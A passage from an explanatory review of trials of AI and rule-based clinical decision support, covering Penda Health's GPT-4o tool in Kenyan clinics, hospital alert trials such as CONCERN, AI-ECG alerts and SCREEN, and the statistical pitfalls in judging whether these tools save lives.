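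Officers also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the model's first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and hardly changed in the other group. That may be a lasting benefit, but it makes later comparisons harder, because officers who have used the tool may keep working differently without it.

OpenAI paid for the study, and its staff helped to analyse it and chose the graders. The graders' agreement on whether a note contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement between graders who don't know which group a note came from would tend to hide a difference rather than create one. A bigger concern is that officers with AI wrote longer notes, a median of about 600 characters against 490 by the end. Graders may have given them credit for recording things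 that the other officers had done but not written down.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, and the difference could be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call. Two patients in the study died. One was a young adult with chest pain whose officer could not see the model's red alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose officer had the tool, but the alerts were not yet reliably visible, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them.

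### The randomised trial

The trial began four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers across all 16 clinics, 52 to the traffic-light tool and 51 to the same record system with the tool switched off. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and counted each patient in the group of the officer who treated them.

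The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event, and a third settled disagreements. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew which group the patient was in.

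The researchers analysed 9,347 patients, after leaving out those they could not reach and visits that might have mixed the two groups.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admission or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median length of visit | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of treatment failure with AI were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, this means about 23% fewer of them. The researchers' best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The result is therefore compatible with a useful benefit, no effect or a slight harm. Reviewers linked no serious adverse event to the tool.

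### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Before adjustment, the officers without AI did slightly better, with an odds ratio of (102/4,591) / (94/4,560), or 1.08. After adjustment, the odds ratio is 0.77, which favours the officers with AI. Adjustment can reverse a result in this way when the two groups have different mixes of clinics, and in this trial the mixes were very different.

| Clinic | Patients with AI | Patients without AI |
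|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 1,088 | 401 |
| Pipeline | 90 | 585 |
| Kawangware | 329 | 24 |
| Umoja 1 | 310 | 723 |

Zimmerman supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the comparison group. If its patients were more likely to return with unresolved symptoms regardless of their care, the AI group would look worse for that reason alone.

This example uses the real enrolment at two of the clinics, Zimmerman and Pipeline, but the failure rates are invented. Suppose that without AI, treatment fails for 4% of patients at Zimmerman and 1% at Pipeline, and that AI cuts both rates by a quarter.

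| | Expected failures with AI | Expected failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 32.6 of 1,088 (3.0%) | 16.0 of 401 (4.0%) |
| Pipeline | 0.7 of 90 (0.75%) | 5.9 of 585 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33.3 of 1,178 (2.8%) | 21.9 of 986 (2.2%) |

AI does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients came from the clinic where failure is common. This is called Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within the same clinic, as adjustment does, largely removes the problem, so the adjusted result is more reliable.

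The adjusted result is still less secure than one that was the same before and after adjustment. The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent pieces of evidence, because there were only 196 failures in all, about 12 per clinic, and the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. If the team had divided the officers in each clinic evenly between the groups, as Penda had done in the earlier study, the raw and adjusted figures would probably have been closer.

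### Better notes, similar prescriptions

The panel of family physicians also graded 2,000 notes from the trial. Officers with AI had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). These results support the earlier finding about notes. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no role in it, although the company had given Penda computing credits and technical advice.

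Prescribing did not clearly change for the conditions the researchers singled out. The odds ratio was 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) for correct antibiotic use and 0.76 (0.17 to 3.43) for wrongly prescribing malaria drugs. Both ranges are wide enough to include a large change in either direction. There was also no clear difference in how often officers diagnosed high blood pressure or started treatment for it.

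Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, perhaps because officers chose cheaper ones. Running the model cost about 4 cents per patient, so the tool may have paid for itself, though the 4 cents excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software.

### A thousand red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red alert. It rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's response was justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716.

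Officers had rejected the advice outright in at most 232 of the 716 responses that the panel criticised. They had followed it fully in at most another 195, which leaves at least 289 in which they followed only part of it. An officer might, for example, add a missing temperature but keep an antibiotic that the patient did not need. Officers mostly accepted too little of the advice, whereas the usual worry about automation bias is that clinicians accept too much.

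The panel may have been too hard on some officers, because an officer sees the patient, while the model and the panel have only the record. In the survey by Korom and colleagues, one clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. But such cases are unlikely to explain 716 unjustified responses.

### Whether better notes mean better care

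*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested how well graded notes reflect the care a patient needs, working with 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each worker examined a patient, wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and revised the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without being told which was which.

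After seeing the model's advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of visits they said the model had helped them provide better care. But the doctors who had seen the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans. The share was only about one percentage point lower for the revised plans, a difference that could be due to chance.

Academic doctors also rated the plans for 59 patients from written records alone. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was about 16 percentage points lower in the revised ones. Doctors who had examined the same patients found a drop of about 4 points, which could be due to chance.

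This does not prove the paper reviewers were wrong. Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors, who had more training, expected more benefit from the extra treatment the model recommended, and they may have been right. The researchers had also chosen the 59 patients because their ratings were unusually bad or had changed a lot.

Laboratory tests provided an objective check. With the model's advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative but more unnecessary tests for urinary infection and anaemia. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the workers followed about a third. They were only slightly better than chance at picking the recommendations that brought their plan closer to the doctor's.

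The health workers in Kano were not treating the patients, and they had less responsibility than Penda's officers have in their daily work. The results are still a reason to interpret the Kenyan notes cautiously. A model that reads a note can easily improve its text, but it can improve care only if the note contains the relevant facts and the clinician changes the right thing.

### How large a trial would have to be

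The planners of the Kenyan trial expected 2% of patients to fail treatment without AI and wanted to be able to detect a fall to 1%. Few changes to primary care halve the rate of treatment failure, so a smaller benefit was always more likely. The number of patients needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with AI. The figure 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false positive, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0353 / 0.000016, or about 17,300 patients per group.

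The trial randomised officers, who saw about 91 patients each, so this number has to be multiplied by the design effect. Assuming an intraclass correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9, which raises the number to about 33,000.

| Failure rate falls from 2.0% to | Patients per group, if independent | Patients per group, 91 per officer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2,300 | 4,400 |
| 1.5% (about the trial's own estimate) | 10,800 | 20,500 |
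| 1.6% | 17,300 | 33,000 |

The trial had about 4,700 patients per group, enough to detect a halving of the outcome rate but not a much smaller drop. Even with the smaller design effect of 1.5 that the planners assumed, detecting a fall to 1.6% would have required about 26,000 patients per group.

Running the trial for longer would not have solved the problem. However many patients each officer sees, a group's effective sample size cannot exceed the number of officers divided by the intraclass correlation. With about 52 officers per group and a correlation of 0.01, that limit is about 5,200 independent patients, far below the 17,300 needed. A trial would need at least 173 officers per group, more than three times as many as Penda's trial had, and in practice it would need far more.

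The trial's designers ruled out one way around this problem, which was to have every officer work with and without the tool in alternate weeks, as in the American trial of sepsis reminders. Penda's officers seemed to learn from the alerts, so they would probably have carried some of the benefit into the weeks without the tool.

Detecting an effect on hospital admissions or deaths would take even more patients. In the comparison group, 17 of 4,654 patients went into hospital or died. A trial would need about 60,000 patients per group to detect a 25% reduction in that rate, before allowing for clustering. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior authors, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The team considered extending the trial but decided against it because of the cost and logistics.

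### What to count in primary care

AI Consult comments on coughs, rashes, pregnancies, high blood pressure and missing vital signs, so a trial can't capture its effects by counting cases of one disease, the way a stroke drug trial counts strokes. Agweyu and colleagues call the choice of a main outcome for such a tool an open question, and each available option has a serious weakness.

Treatment failure within 14 days was measured across all patients, but most of them would have recovered anyway. About 60% of the trial's patients had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up on their own. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, told the University of Birmingham that even a real improvement in clinicians' reasoning may therefore change outcomes only slightly. The benefit of treating high blood pressure appears over years, as fewer strokes and heart attacks, so a two-week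 follow-up would miss it.

The measure can also miss the most serious mistakes. If Njeri had sent home the baby with the heart defect, he might have seemed well on day 14 and counted as a success. Better advice could even raise the failure rate, because the trial counts a return with unresolved symptoms as a failure. Korom and colleagues found that officers with AI were less likely to leave out patient education and follow-up plans, and a parent who knows which signs to watch for may bring a child back sooner.

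Patients' reports of how they feel can mislead for a different reason: patients may be more satisfied when they leave with a drug, even one they do not need. In the earlier study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. A tool that reduces unnecessary antibiotics could therefore make patients less satisfied while improving their care.

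A narrower outcome would be clearer. Researchers could follow adults with high blood pressure and measure whether it was under control six months later, since lowering blood pressure reliably prevents strokes. But only 5% of the trial's patients, 495 people, had a cardiovascular diagnosis, so the trial would have to enrol many more visits to find enough suitable patients, and it would not measure the effect on the other 95%. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), the sponsor's summary of the plan, describes a combination of the two approaches, with a broad main outcome and separate checks on blood pressure, diabetes, malnutrition and prescribing, though each separate check would include few patients.

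### Small effect, no effect or unused advice

AI Consult may not have helped patients. The raw failure rates were nearly the same, prescribing did not clearly change, and the Nigerian doctors who examined patients saw little improvement. Penda may also have had less room to improve than most clinics. Korom and colleagues report that an earlier rule-based system and other quality work had raised Penda's adherence to guidelines from about 40% to more than 90%.

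The evidence fits a small benefit at least as well as it fits no benefit. The adjusted estimate favours AI, and the confidence interval extends to a 45% fall in the odds of failure. If the tool prevents five failures per 1,000 patients and the model's fees are 4 cents per patient, each failure avoided costs $8 in fees. A clinic network might reasonably pay that. A trial that cannot detect an effect of this size is weak evidence against the tool, though it isn't evidence that the tool works.

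Any benefit may also have been smaller because officers left so much advice unused. In the earlier study, the reduction in treatment errors was about three times as large after Penda started coaching officers and showing them their scores. The trial added no such incentives because the researchers wanted to see how the tool worked in routine care. Some comparison officers had probably just spent weeks using the tool and may have learned from it, which would make the two groups more alike. The earlier study had given it to about half of Penda's officers, and the trial randomised officers in the same clinics a few days after that study ended.

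Redundancy explains less here than it does for sepsis alerts. Most red alerts gave sound advice, and the panel usually thought the officer should have responded differently. This suggests the advice often contained something the officer had not thought of or had not acted on. It remains uncertain how often the advice would have made a difference to the patient's health.

The trial also tested an old model, GPT-4o, which Penda chose partly because it answered quickly. Newer models reason much better on written cases and might notice dangers that GPT-4o missed. In three of the safety reports from the earlier study, for example, GPT-4o failed to suggest a safer alternative, including one involving a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. But even a perfect model could have improved at most the 8% of red alerts that the panel did not rate as safe and appropriate, while officers did not fully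 follow 80% of all red alerts. Unless officers respond differently, a better model may improve the advice without changing care much.

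## Hospital trials that measured deaths

Serious outcomes were too rare in the Kenyan clinics for a trial of that size to detect a modest difference. Hospital patients die more often, so a hospital trial has a better chance of detecting one. But none of the 88 randomised trials of medical AI published by April 2024 had deaths as its main outcome, according to the cardiologist Topol in *When medical AI is lifesaving*. Two large trials have since reported that AI warnings reduced deaths, by 17% and 36%. A third trial found fewer deaths with an alert that doesn't use AI. These trials come closest to showing that decision support saves lives, but each has a weakness that could explain at least part of the benefit.

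### A score built from nurses' behaviour

The largest reported effect comes from CONCERN, the warning system that scores patients by how their nurses behave. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned half of 74 units in four northeastern US hospitals to see the score, while the other half carried on as before. The trial ran for a year in each of two health systems between October 2020 and October 2022, and the analysis included 60,893 hospital stays.

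*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) gives examples of what the model detects. A nurse who notices a subtle change may take vital signs every two hours when ward policy calls for every six. A nurse may also withhold a dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because a patient's pulse is near 60 when it is usually about 90. Every hour, the model looks for such signs in the last 24 hours of records and estimates the risk that the patient will deteriorate in the next 24. It relies mainly on the times and types of entries and slightly on the wording of nurses' notes, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025).

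CONCERN passes on what one clinician already suspects by showing nurses and doctors its score as a coloured icon on the patient list when they log in. The icon does not interrupt them or tell them what to do, though they can open a screen that lists the reasons for the score. The hospitals kept their existing rules on when to call for help.

| | CONCERN units | Usual-care units | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
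|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | |
| Deaths counted | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Cardiac arrests | 123 | 128 | 0.84 (0.66 to 1.08) |
| Average stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 0.91 (0.90 to 0.93) |

The risk of death was 35.6% lower in the CONCERN units. In absolute terms, deaths fell from 0.95% to 0.55% of patients, or one fewer death for every 250, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

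Patients in the CONCERN units were also 25% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Rossetti and colleagues argue that staff moved patients there while treatment could still change the outcome. In a favourable review for doctors, *Machine learning unlocks a treasure trove of insights from nursing documentation*, Liu advises hospitals to add intensive-care capacity before installing such a system.

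The effect is surprisingly large for a coloured icon. The adjusted ratios imply about 100 fewer deaths in the CONCERN units than under usual care, and about 100 more transfers to intensive care. Unless staff also saved many patients on the wards, intensive care would have had to save nearly all of the extra patients to account for the fall in deaths.

### Which deaths CONCERN counted

Part of the effect may come from how the researchers counted deaths. They followed each patient only until the first recorded event, and they describe the 181 and 265 deaths as cases where death was the patient's "first negative event". The other figures fit this description. In the CONCERN units, the 30,754 patients who went home alive plus the deaths, cardiac arrests, sepsis cases and transfers add up to exactly 33,024, the number of stays. The usual-care figures add up in the same way. So if a patient went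 to intensive care and died there a week later, the researchers apparently counted a transfer and no death.

CONCERN increased transfers, and deaths after a transfer were not counted. About 2,090 patients in the CONCERN units and 2,080 in the usual-care units had an event other than death first. If 15% of these patients later died in both groups, total deaths would be 1.5% in the CONCERN group and 2.1% in the usual-care group, a fall of 28%, compared with 42% in the raw counts. The difference would disappear if 24% of these patients died in the CONCERN group and 15% in the usual-care group.

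The exclusions could have a similar effect. The trial left out patients who, before any of the events, received a do-not-resuscitate order or moved to comfort care. If a red score led doctors to discuss a dying patient's wishes sooner, and she chose not to be resuscitated, she would drop out of the CONCERN group and her death would not count.

The usual-care group also had more intensive care units than the CONCERN group (12 versus nine), and its patients were about a year older and had slightly more long-term illness. Rossetti and colleagues adjusted for these differences. Patients who moved between units could change groups during their stay, because the analysis assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. The benefit may still be real, but the true effect on all deaths could be much smaller than 35.6%.

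### Warnings from a heart tracing

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that uses an ECG to estimate a patient's risk of dying. The trial covered 15,965 patients of 39 doctors at two hospitals in Taiwan. For a randomly chosen half of the patients, the doctor received the AI's report, plus a text message within minutes if the risk was high. High risk meant a score above that of 95% of the population in earlier research, and about 10% of emergency and ward patients exceeded this cut-off.

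Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the comparison group had died. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of deaths over time in the two groups, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). Nearly all of the benefit was in patients with high-risk ECGs, whose hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). Topol estimates the gain at about seven lives per 100 of these patients. They were roughly a tenth of all patients, so this equals about 0.7 lives per 100 patients overall, the whole difference between 4.3% and 3.6%.

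Chin Lin, who led the research, told Merschel (2023), in *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?*, that the team had asked doctors to take the alerts seriously and choose the care themselves. Flagged patients received more intensive care than similar patients in the comparison group. Lin said doctors would have given intensive care to patients with clear critical symptoms anyway, and that patients with less obvious signs benefited most. We would expect this pattern if the redundancy argument is right.

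Hsieh, Lin and colleagues, in *Economic analysis of an AI-enabled ECG alert system*, found higher spending on drugs and intensive care in the alert group. Total costs were similar, at $6,204 per patient in the alert group and $5,803 in the control group. The estimated cost was $59,500 per death averted, with a very wide margin of error.

It is less clear how the alerts saved lives. Among high-risk patients, heart-related deaths fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, which is about two of the seven lives saved per 100, so most of the benefit came from fewer deaths from other causes. In the comparison group, patients with a high-risk ECG were also more likely to die of sepsis and cancer. The model seems to measure how ill a patient is overall, and its score rose with age, heart rate and a standard early warning score, all of which doctors can already see.

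Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved in the trial, told Merschel that the results may have less to do with the AI's predictions than with the time and tests that clinicians gave a subset of patients, since closely watched patients tend to do better. If he is right, the alert helped by directing clinicians' attention, though the AI chose which patients received it. A trial comparing this alert with one based on age and heart rate would show how much the ECG model adds.

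Many of the researchers could profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system adopt the algorithm, which their institution has licensed to a computer manufacturer.

### A sepsis alert with three rules

The SCREEN trial (2025) tested a much simpler tool at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. Its alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. A nurse could work this out from the bedside chart. Each alert was linked to a structured assessment in the record system that prompted steps such as blood cultures, fluids and antibiotics.

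SCREEN was a stepped-wedge cluster-randomised trial, in which every ward started without the tool and groups of wards switched to it one after another in random order. Before a ward switched, the software ran silently there. The trial covered 60,055 admissions between October 2019 and July 2021.

The appraisal by Critical Care Reviews shows how much the result depends on statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days with screening (937 of 29,442) and 3.1% without it (961 of 30,613). After adjustment for clustering and time period, the risk of death was 15% lower with screening (ratio 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93).

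In a stepped-wedge trial, an alert can prevent deaths even if the raw death rate is no lower among patients screened with it. Most unscreened patients come early in the trial and most screened patients come late, so a rise in death rates over time can hide the benefit. Suppose, using invented rates, that 2.8% of patients would die without alerts in the first half of the trial and 4.1% in the second. If three-quarters of the unscreened patients come in the first half, 3.1% of them die. If three-quarters of the screened patients come in the second half, 3.8% of them would die without alerts, and an alert that prevents 15% of deaths lowers this to 3.2%. SCREEN's raw death rates were also 3.1% and 3.2%. But its estimate of the benefit depends on how much death rates were rising anyway, which is hard to estimate because the trial ran through the COVID-19 pandemic. On admission, 11.8% of screened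 patients had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of unscreened patients.

The changes in care look too small to explain the reported reduction in deaths. Among patients who triggered an alert, 80.8% started new antibiotics during their ward stay when staff could see the alert, compared with 72.2% when it was silent. The screening group had 4,299 such patients, so about 370 more of them received new antibiotics than would have without visible alerts. The adjusted analysis implies that the alerts prevented about 140 deaths, or one for every two or three of these additional patients treated. Antibiotics are unlikely to prevent that many deaths, although some patients who would have received them anyway may have got them sooner.

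Screened patients also had more emergency resuscitation calls (adjusted odds ratio 1.24), more new dialysis or similar kidney treatment (1.20) and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile* (1.30), a bowel infection that antibiotics can trigger. They needed fewer drugs to raise their blood pressure and acquired fewer drug-resistant bacteria. These results suggest that treating more patients for sepsis has harms as well as benefits.

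### Two trials in monitored patients

A much smaller trial at the University of California, San Francisco, published in 2017, was the first to report that a machine-learned sepsis alert reduced deaths. Researchers randomly assigned 142 patients in two intensive care units to monitoring by an existing rule-based detector, either alone or with a machine-learned model from Dascena. The model triggered a phone call to the charge nurse when it predicted severe sepsis. Six of the 67 patients monitored with the model died (9.0%), compared with 16 of the other 75 (21.3%). Patients in the model group received antibiotics an average of 2.8 hours earlier and stayed in the hospital an average of 10.3 days instead of 13.0.

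A 58% reduction in deaths is far more than giving antibiotics earlier could plausibly achieve. At the comparison group's death rate, about eight more patients in the alert group would have died, yet only four patients in the comparison group had septic shock, the deadliest form of sepsis. The trial used one-sided tests, which assume that the alert could not do harm. This halves the p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the alert did nothing. With the usual two-sided test, the p-value for length of stay, the trial's main outcome, would be about 0.08, above the conventional cutoff of 0.05. The p-value for deaths would still be below 0.05, but one more death in the alert group would have raised it to about 0.07.

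*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a different approach, a system that turns the signals from bedside heart monitors into a continuous picture of a patient's risk. The display had seemed promising in an earlier comparison without random assignment. In a surgical intensive care unit, 34 patients developed septic shock in the seven months before staff began using it and 17 in the seven months after, according to *Journal of Clinical Monitoring and Computing end of year summary 2019*.

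The randomised trial assigned the display to some beds and not others, and it shows how hard it is to keep groups comparable on a working ward. *Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Based Risk Analytics for Early Detection* (Malpass, Jones and colleagues, 2024) analysed the costs of 10,422 patients and found that costs were 10% to 22% higher in the display group. It also found that, among patients who changed beds, those who moved to a bed with the display were sicker. Staff may have moved the patients who worried them most to the beds where they could watch them best. If so, the display group would tend to do worse and cost more even if the software helped, and a finding of no benefit would be as hard to interpret as a finding of harm.

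### Four questions for each trial

| Trial | Was the outcome chosen in advance? | Was it large enough? | Could staff in the comparison group learn from the alerts? | Has anyone repeated it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCERN | Yes: deaths and length of stay | Yes, for the effect it reported | A little: patients moved between units | No repeat known |
| ECG alerts | Yes: deaths within 90 days | Barely | Yes: the same doctors treated both groups | No, though a related trial found no fall in deaths |
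| SCREEN | Yes: deaths in hospital by day 90 | Nearly: it planned for 65,250 patients | A little: staff saw some alerts meant to be silent | No repeat known |
| San Francisco | Only length of stay was the main outcome | No: 22 deaths | Yes: the same units treated both groups | No repeat known |
| Monitor display | The team published a protocol in 2021 | It had 10,422 patients | Yes: patients changed beds | No repeat known |

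CONCERN's 2021 protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, lists deaths in hospital as an outcome. The team had planned to compare whole units over time, but later analysed individual stays instead because so many patients moved between units. That reason is sensible, but how the final analysis counted deaths matters more than the change of plan.

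CONCERN's result is less certain than its 60,893 stays suggest. The researchers say they allowed for clustering by unit, yet their confidence interval for deaths is about as narrow as it would be if every patient were independent. Each unit had about 820 stays, so an intraclass correlation of only 0.001 would give a design effect of 1.8 and widen the interval to between 0.50 and 0.83, which would still show a clear benefit.

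The ECG trial had about 8,000 patients in each group. It would have needed about 12,000 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 4.3% to 3.6%. A handful more deaths in the alert group would have made the overall result non-significant. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless rates the trial at low risk of bias.

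Learning by staff in the comparison group hides a benefit, so it is a bigger concern when a trial finds no effect. In SCREEN, nurses acknowledged 12% of the alerts for patients in the comparison group, probably because some patients moved between wards and some wards were about to start using the alerts. Competition for beds could have the opposite effect. If a flagged patient in the Taiwanese trial took the last intensive-care bed, a patient in the comparison group may have gone without one, which would make the benefit look larger than it was.

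*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, a trial of 13,631 inpatients in Taiwan, is the closest thing to a repeat of the ECG trial. Doctors who received its AI reports found more patients with a weakly pumping heart, but 4.3% of patients died within 30 days when doctors received the reports and 4.5% when they didn't (hazard ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.17). The model was designed to detect one heart condition instead of the general risk of death, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier trial. Taj and colleagues rate the Taiwan trial at high risk of bias, partly because its team changed the main outcome.

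### Does a tool have to add new information?

CONCERN and SCREEN are evidence against the strong form of the redundancy argument, that a tool can help only if it gives clinicians information that none of them has. CONCERN bases its warning on a nurse's existing worry, and SCREEN adds up three signs that are already in the chart. If either tool really saved lives, it did so by getting known facts to somebody who could act on them, or by making staff act sooner. The reminders for sepsis care changed treatment in the second way, by prompting clinicians who already thought sepsis was likely.

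All of these trials fit a weaker form of the argument, that a warning can help only if it gives new information to the person who decides on treatment or prompts them to do something they would otherwise have put off. A nurse's suspicion can be new to the doctor. The ECG alerts helped most when patients' doctors were least likely to be worried. In SCREEN, nearly three-quarters of the patients with silent alerts got new antibiotics anyway, which left few for a visible alert to help.

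SCREEN also suggests that the model's sophistication may matter less than what staff do after the alert. Its three rules are simpler than any machine-learned model, but each alert led to a set of steps for staff to follow. A better model may still help a little. Taj and colleagues describe a trial in a Thai emergency department that compared a machine-learned sepsis alert with a conventional rule-based one in 574 patients with sepsis. With the machine-learned alert, 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour, and 60.1% did with the rule-based one. The median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46, and the trial was far too small to show an effect on deaths.

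The case for weakening the strong form of the claim rests mostly on CONCERN, because SCREEN's benefit appears only after adjustment. Rossetti and colleagues agreed to share their data with other researchers after publication. If the data include deaths after a transfer to intensive care, another team could count every death in the two groups and see how much of the reported 35.6% reduction in the risk of death remains.

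## Studies of deployed systems without randomisation

Most hospitals that install an alert switch it on for everyone, which leaves no comparison group. Researchers can still study its effects in two main ways. A before-and-after study compares patients treated before and after the software went live. A cohort study follows one group of patients and compares, for example, those whose alerts got a quick response with those whose alerts did not. Both can cover tens of thousands of patients in ordinary care, and both show whether clinicians use the tool. But the patients being compared may have fared differently for reasons unrelated to the software.

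### Quick and slow answers to a sepsis alert

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System whose users Henry and colleagues interviewed, is a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University using machine learning. In 2022, its developers published results from five hospitals. When the software flagged a patient, a clinician was expected to open the alert and record whether the patient had sepsis. Clinicians opened 89% of the alerts, a very high share for this kind of system.

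Among the study's 6,877 patients with sepsis, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours died less often than the rest. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports an adjusted difference of 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), or a relative difference of 18.7% (9.4% to 27.0%). These figures imply death rates of about 14% in the first group and 18% in the second.

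TREWS had flagged the patients in both groups, so the study compared quick responses with slow ones and had no group treated without the software. Such a comparison risks confounding by response, which means that whatever made the response quick or slow also affected the patient's chance of survival. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the example of an overwhelmed team, which may leave an alert unanswered for hours and also give worse care in other ways. Clinicians were also more likely to dismiss TREWS alerts for patients with sepsis when the case was complex or the symptoms were unusual.

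An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis trigger an alert. Half have a typical illness with a 10% risk of death, half have a complex one with a 20% risk, and a quick response doesn't change the risk in either group.

| | Confirmed within three hours | Deaths | Not confirmed in time | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical illness | 400 | 40 | 100 | 10 |
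| Complex illness | 200 | 40 | 300 | 60 |
| All patients | 600 | 80 (13.3%) | 400 | 70 (17.5%) |

The patients with a quick response die 24% less often only because more of them had the typical illness. If the record shows who had a complex illness, researchers can compare patients with the same type of illness, and the gap disappears. The TREWS team adjusted for as many such factors as it could, so only unrecorded differences remain a problem. To explain the whole 18.7% reduction in deaths, an unrecorded factor would have to be about 1.8 times as common among patients whose alerts waited and make death about 1.8 times as likely. If one of those figures were lower, the other would have to be higher. A slight imbalance could not do that, but a badly understaffed ward might. The bias could also hide some of the benefit, since clinicians probably respond faster to the sickest patients.

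Even if quick responses did save lives, the alert may not have caused the quick responses. A doctor who already suspects sepsis will confirm the alert at once and order antibiotics, but would have ordered them without the alert. In the AI stethoscope trial, a comparison of this kind suggested a large benefit that the randomised comparison did not show. TREWS has no randomised comparison to check its result against.

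Later writers have often dropped this caution. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, calls the TREWS study a trial that showed reduced sepsis mortality. Johns Hopkins and two of the developers have a financial interest in TREWS through a licence to the company Bayesian Health.

### Automatic pages in eleven New Jersey hospitals

The Epic Deterioration Index, from the same company as the Epic Sepsis Model, estimates the risk that a patient will need a rapid response team or intensive care, have a cardiac arrest or die. Rapid response teams are critical-care staff who come to the ward when a patient gets worse. The index calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using 31 items in the patient's record such as vital signs, blood results, nursing assessments and age.

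RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, linked Epic's EDI score to its rapid response teams. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the group chose to alert the team instead of the patient's own doctor or nurse. Pennic (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that a score above 60 sends a notification to the team's phones. The software withholds the notification if the patient already has intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. These rules prevent some alerts about problems staff already know about.

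Researchers from the hospital group and Rutgers University compared 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals before and after the change. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* gives the main results.

| High-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Stays in which staff called the response team | 25.3% | 37.5% |

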